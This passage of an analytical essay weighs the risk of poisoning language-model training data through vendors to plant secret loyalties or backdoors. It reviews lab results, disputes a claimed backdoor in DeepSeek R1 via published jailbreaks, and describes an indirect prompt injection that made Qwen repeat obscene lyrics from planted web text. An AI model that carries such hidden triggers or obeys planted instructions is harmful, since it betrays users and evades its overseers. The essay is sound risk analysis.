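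The poison was also easy to recognize. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poison. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was poison, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

An attacker can hide a simpler preference much better. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes filtered datasets that made models speak warmly of Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. But a model can speak warmly of the United Kingdom without looking for ways to serve its government. Banerjee and Aarne also point to "inductive backdoors", where a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that contain neither.

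Nobody has shown that training data alone can produce the broad kind of loyalty, in which the model itself identifies opportunities to act on it, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists this as an open question. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the narrow kind more reliable, so an attacker might need fewer than their 60,000 conversations.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

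Banerjee and Aarne give one example of poisoning outside the laboratory, which involves R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get chatbots to ignore their restrictions, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that a prompt mentioning Pliny made R1 drop its restrictions without searching the web. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the published jailbreaks.

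The evidence for this is weak. Figueroa and Pliny did not see R1's training data, and they treated the prompt's success as confirmation. They described no control test, such as trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If that had worked equally well, the jailbreaks on GitHub would not explain the prompt's success. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* found that DeepSeek's models were also easy to jailbreak by other means.

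A similar trick on another model worked through web search. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to repeat obscene lyrics by having it search the web, where it found text Pliny had planted months earlier. A security researcher classed this as indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys instructions in material it reads while answering. Such an attack can't explain the R1 result if web search was really off.

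R1 may well have learned about Pliny from public text, since developers train on a lot of it. But Banerjee and Aarne's statement that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model goes beyond the evidence. Even if they are right, the poison came from the open web, not from a vendor.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all the laboratory results and still expect attackers to use another route. Suppose a poisoned batch has a 50% chance of passing review, a 70% chance that the customer uses it, and a 30% chance that its effect survives later training. Suppose the attacker then has a 50% chance of getting the trigger into the model's input in a setting where the attack is useful. Multiplying these invented figures gives about a 5% chance of success, and the attacker may wait months to find out whether the attack worked.

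Someone with enough access to poison a vendor's data could instead steal a copy and sell it immediately. Someone who wants to mislead a model can plant text in the outside sources it consults. Kevin Breen, a security researcher, told The Stack that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be incredibly difficult and that poisoning those outside sources would be much easier.

Attackers with more access also have better options. Forethought suspects that leading developers can't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with a secretly loyal one, which could be much easier than poisoning its training data. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of risk from secret loyalties, and a chief executive who can give orders to the company's own AI systems doesn't need to attack through a data vendor.

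Finally, there is no publicly confirmed attack through a vendor to count against these arguments. Banerjee and Aarne had good reason to cite one, but they cite only DeepSeek R1.

The first two arguments are weaker if the attacker is a patient state. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance that at least one works. Real attempts would not be independent, because a filter that stops one would probably stop others like it, but the attacker can vary them while the vendor pays the annotator's wages. Breen was talking about breaking in, but an annotator already has authorized access. Planted web text also affects only the models that happen to be trained on it, while a backdoor in the customer's model is present wherever that model is used.

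### What the lack of known cases shows

The usual reply to the last argument is that a successful attack would leave no public record. Let *a* be the probability that somebody has poisoned a model through a vendor, judged before looking for reports, and *d* the probability that such an attack would by now be public. If there are no reports, the probability becomes

*a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*).

If *a* is 20% and only one attack in ten becomes public, the lack of reports lowers the probability to 18%. If nine in ten become public, it falls to about 2%.

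For a well-hidden backdoor, *d* is probably low. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for months and the intruder at Juniper for years, even though software is easier to inspect than training data. A customer that found poisoned data might also prefer to drop the vendor quietly.

The reply explains why the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate above the original 20%. Someone who thinks the figure should be 1%, because attackers gain more from theft, can accept the whole reply without changing their estimate.

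The reply is also less convincing for some attacks than for others. A chatbot that promoted one brand to millions of users would probably attract attention, and so would a criminal scheme that cost its victims money. A backdoor is most likely to stay secret before anyone uses it, when it does little harm.
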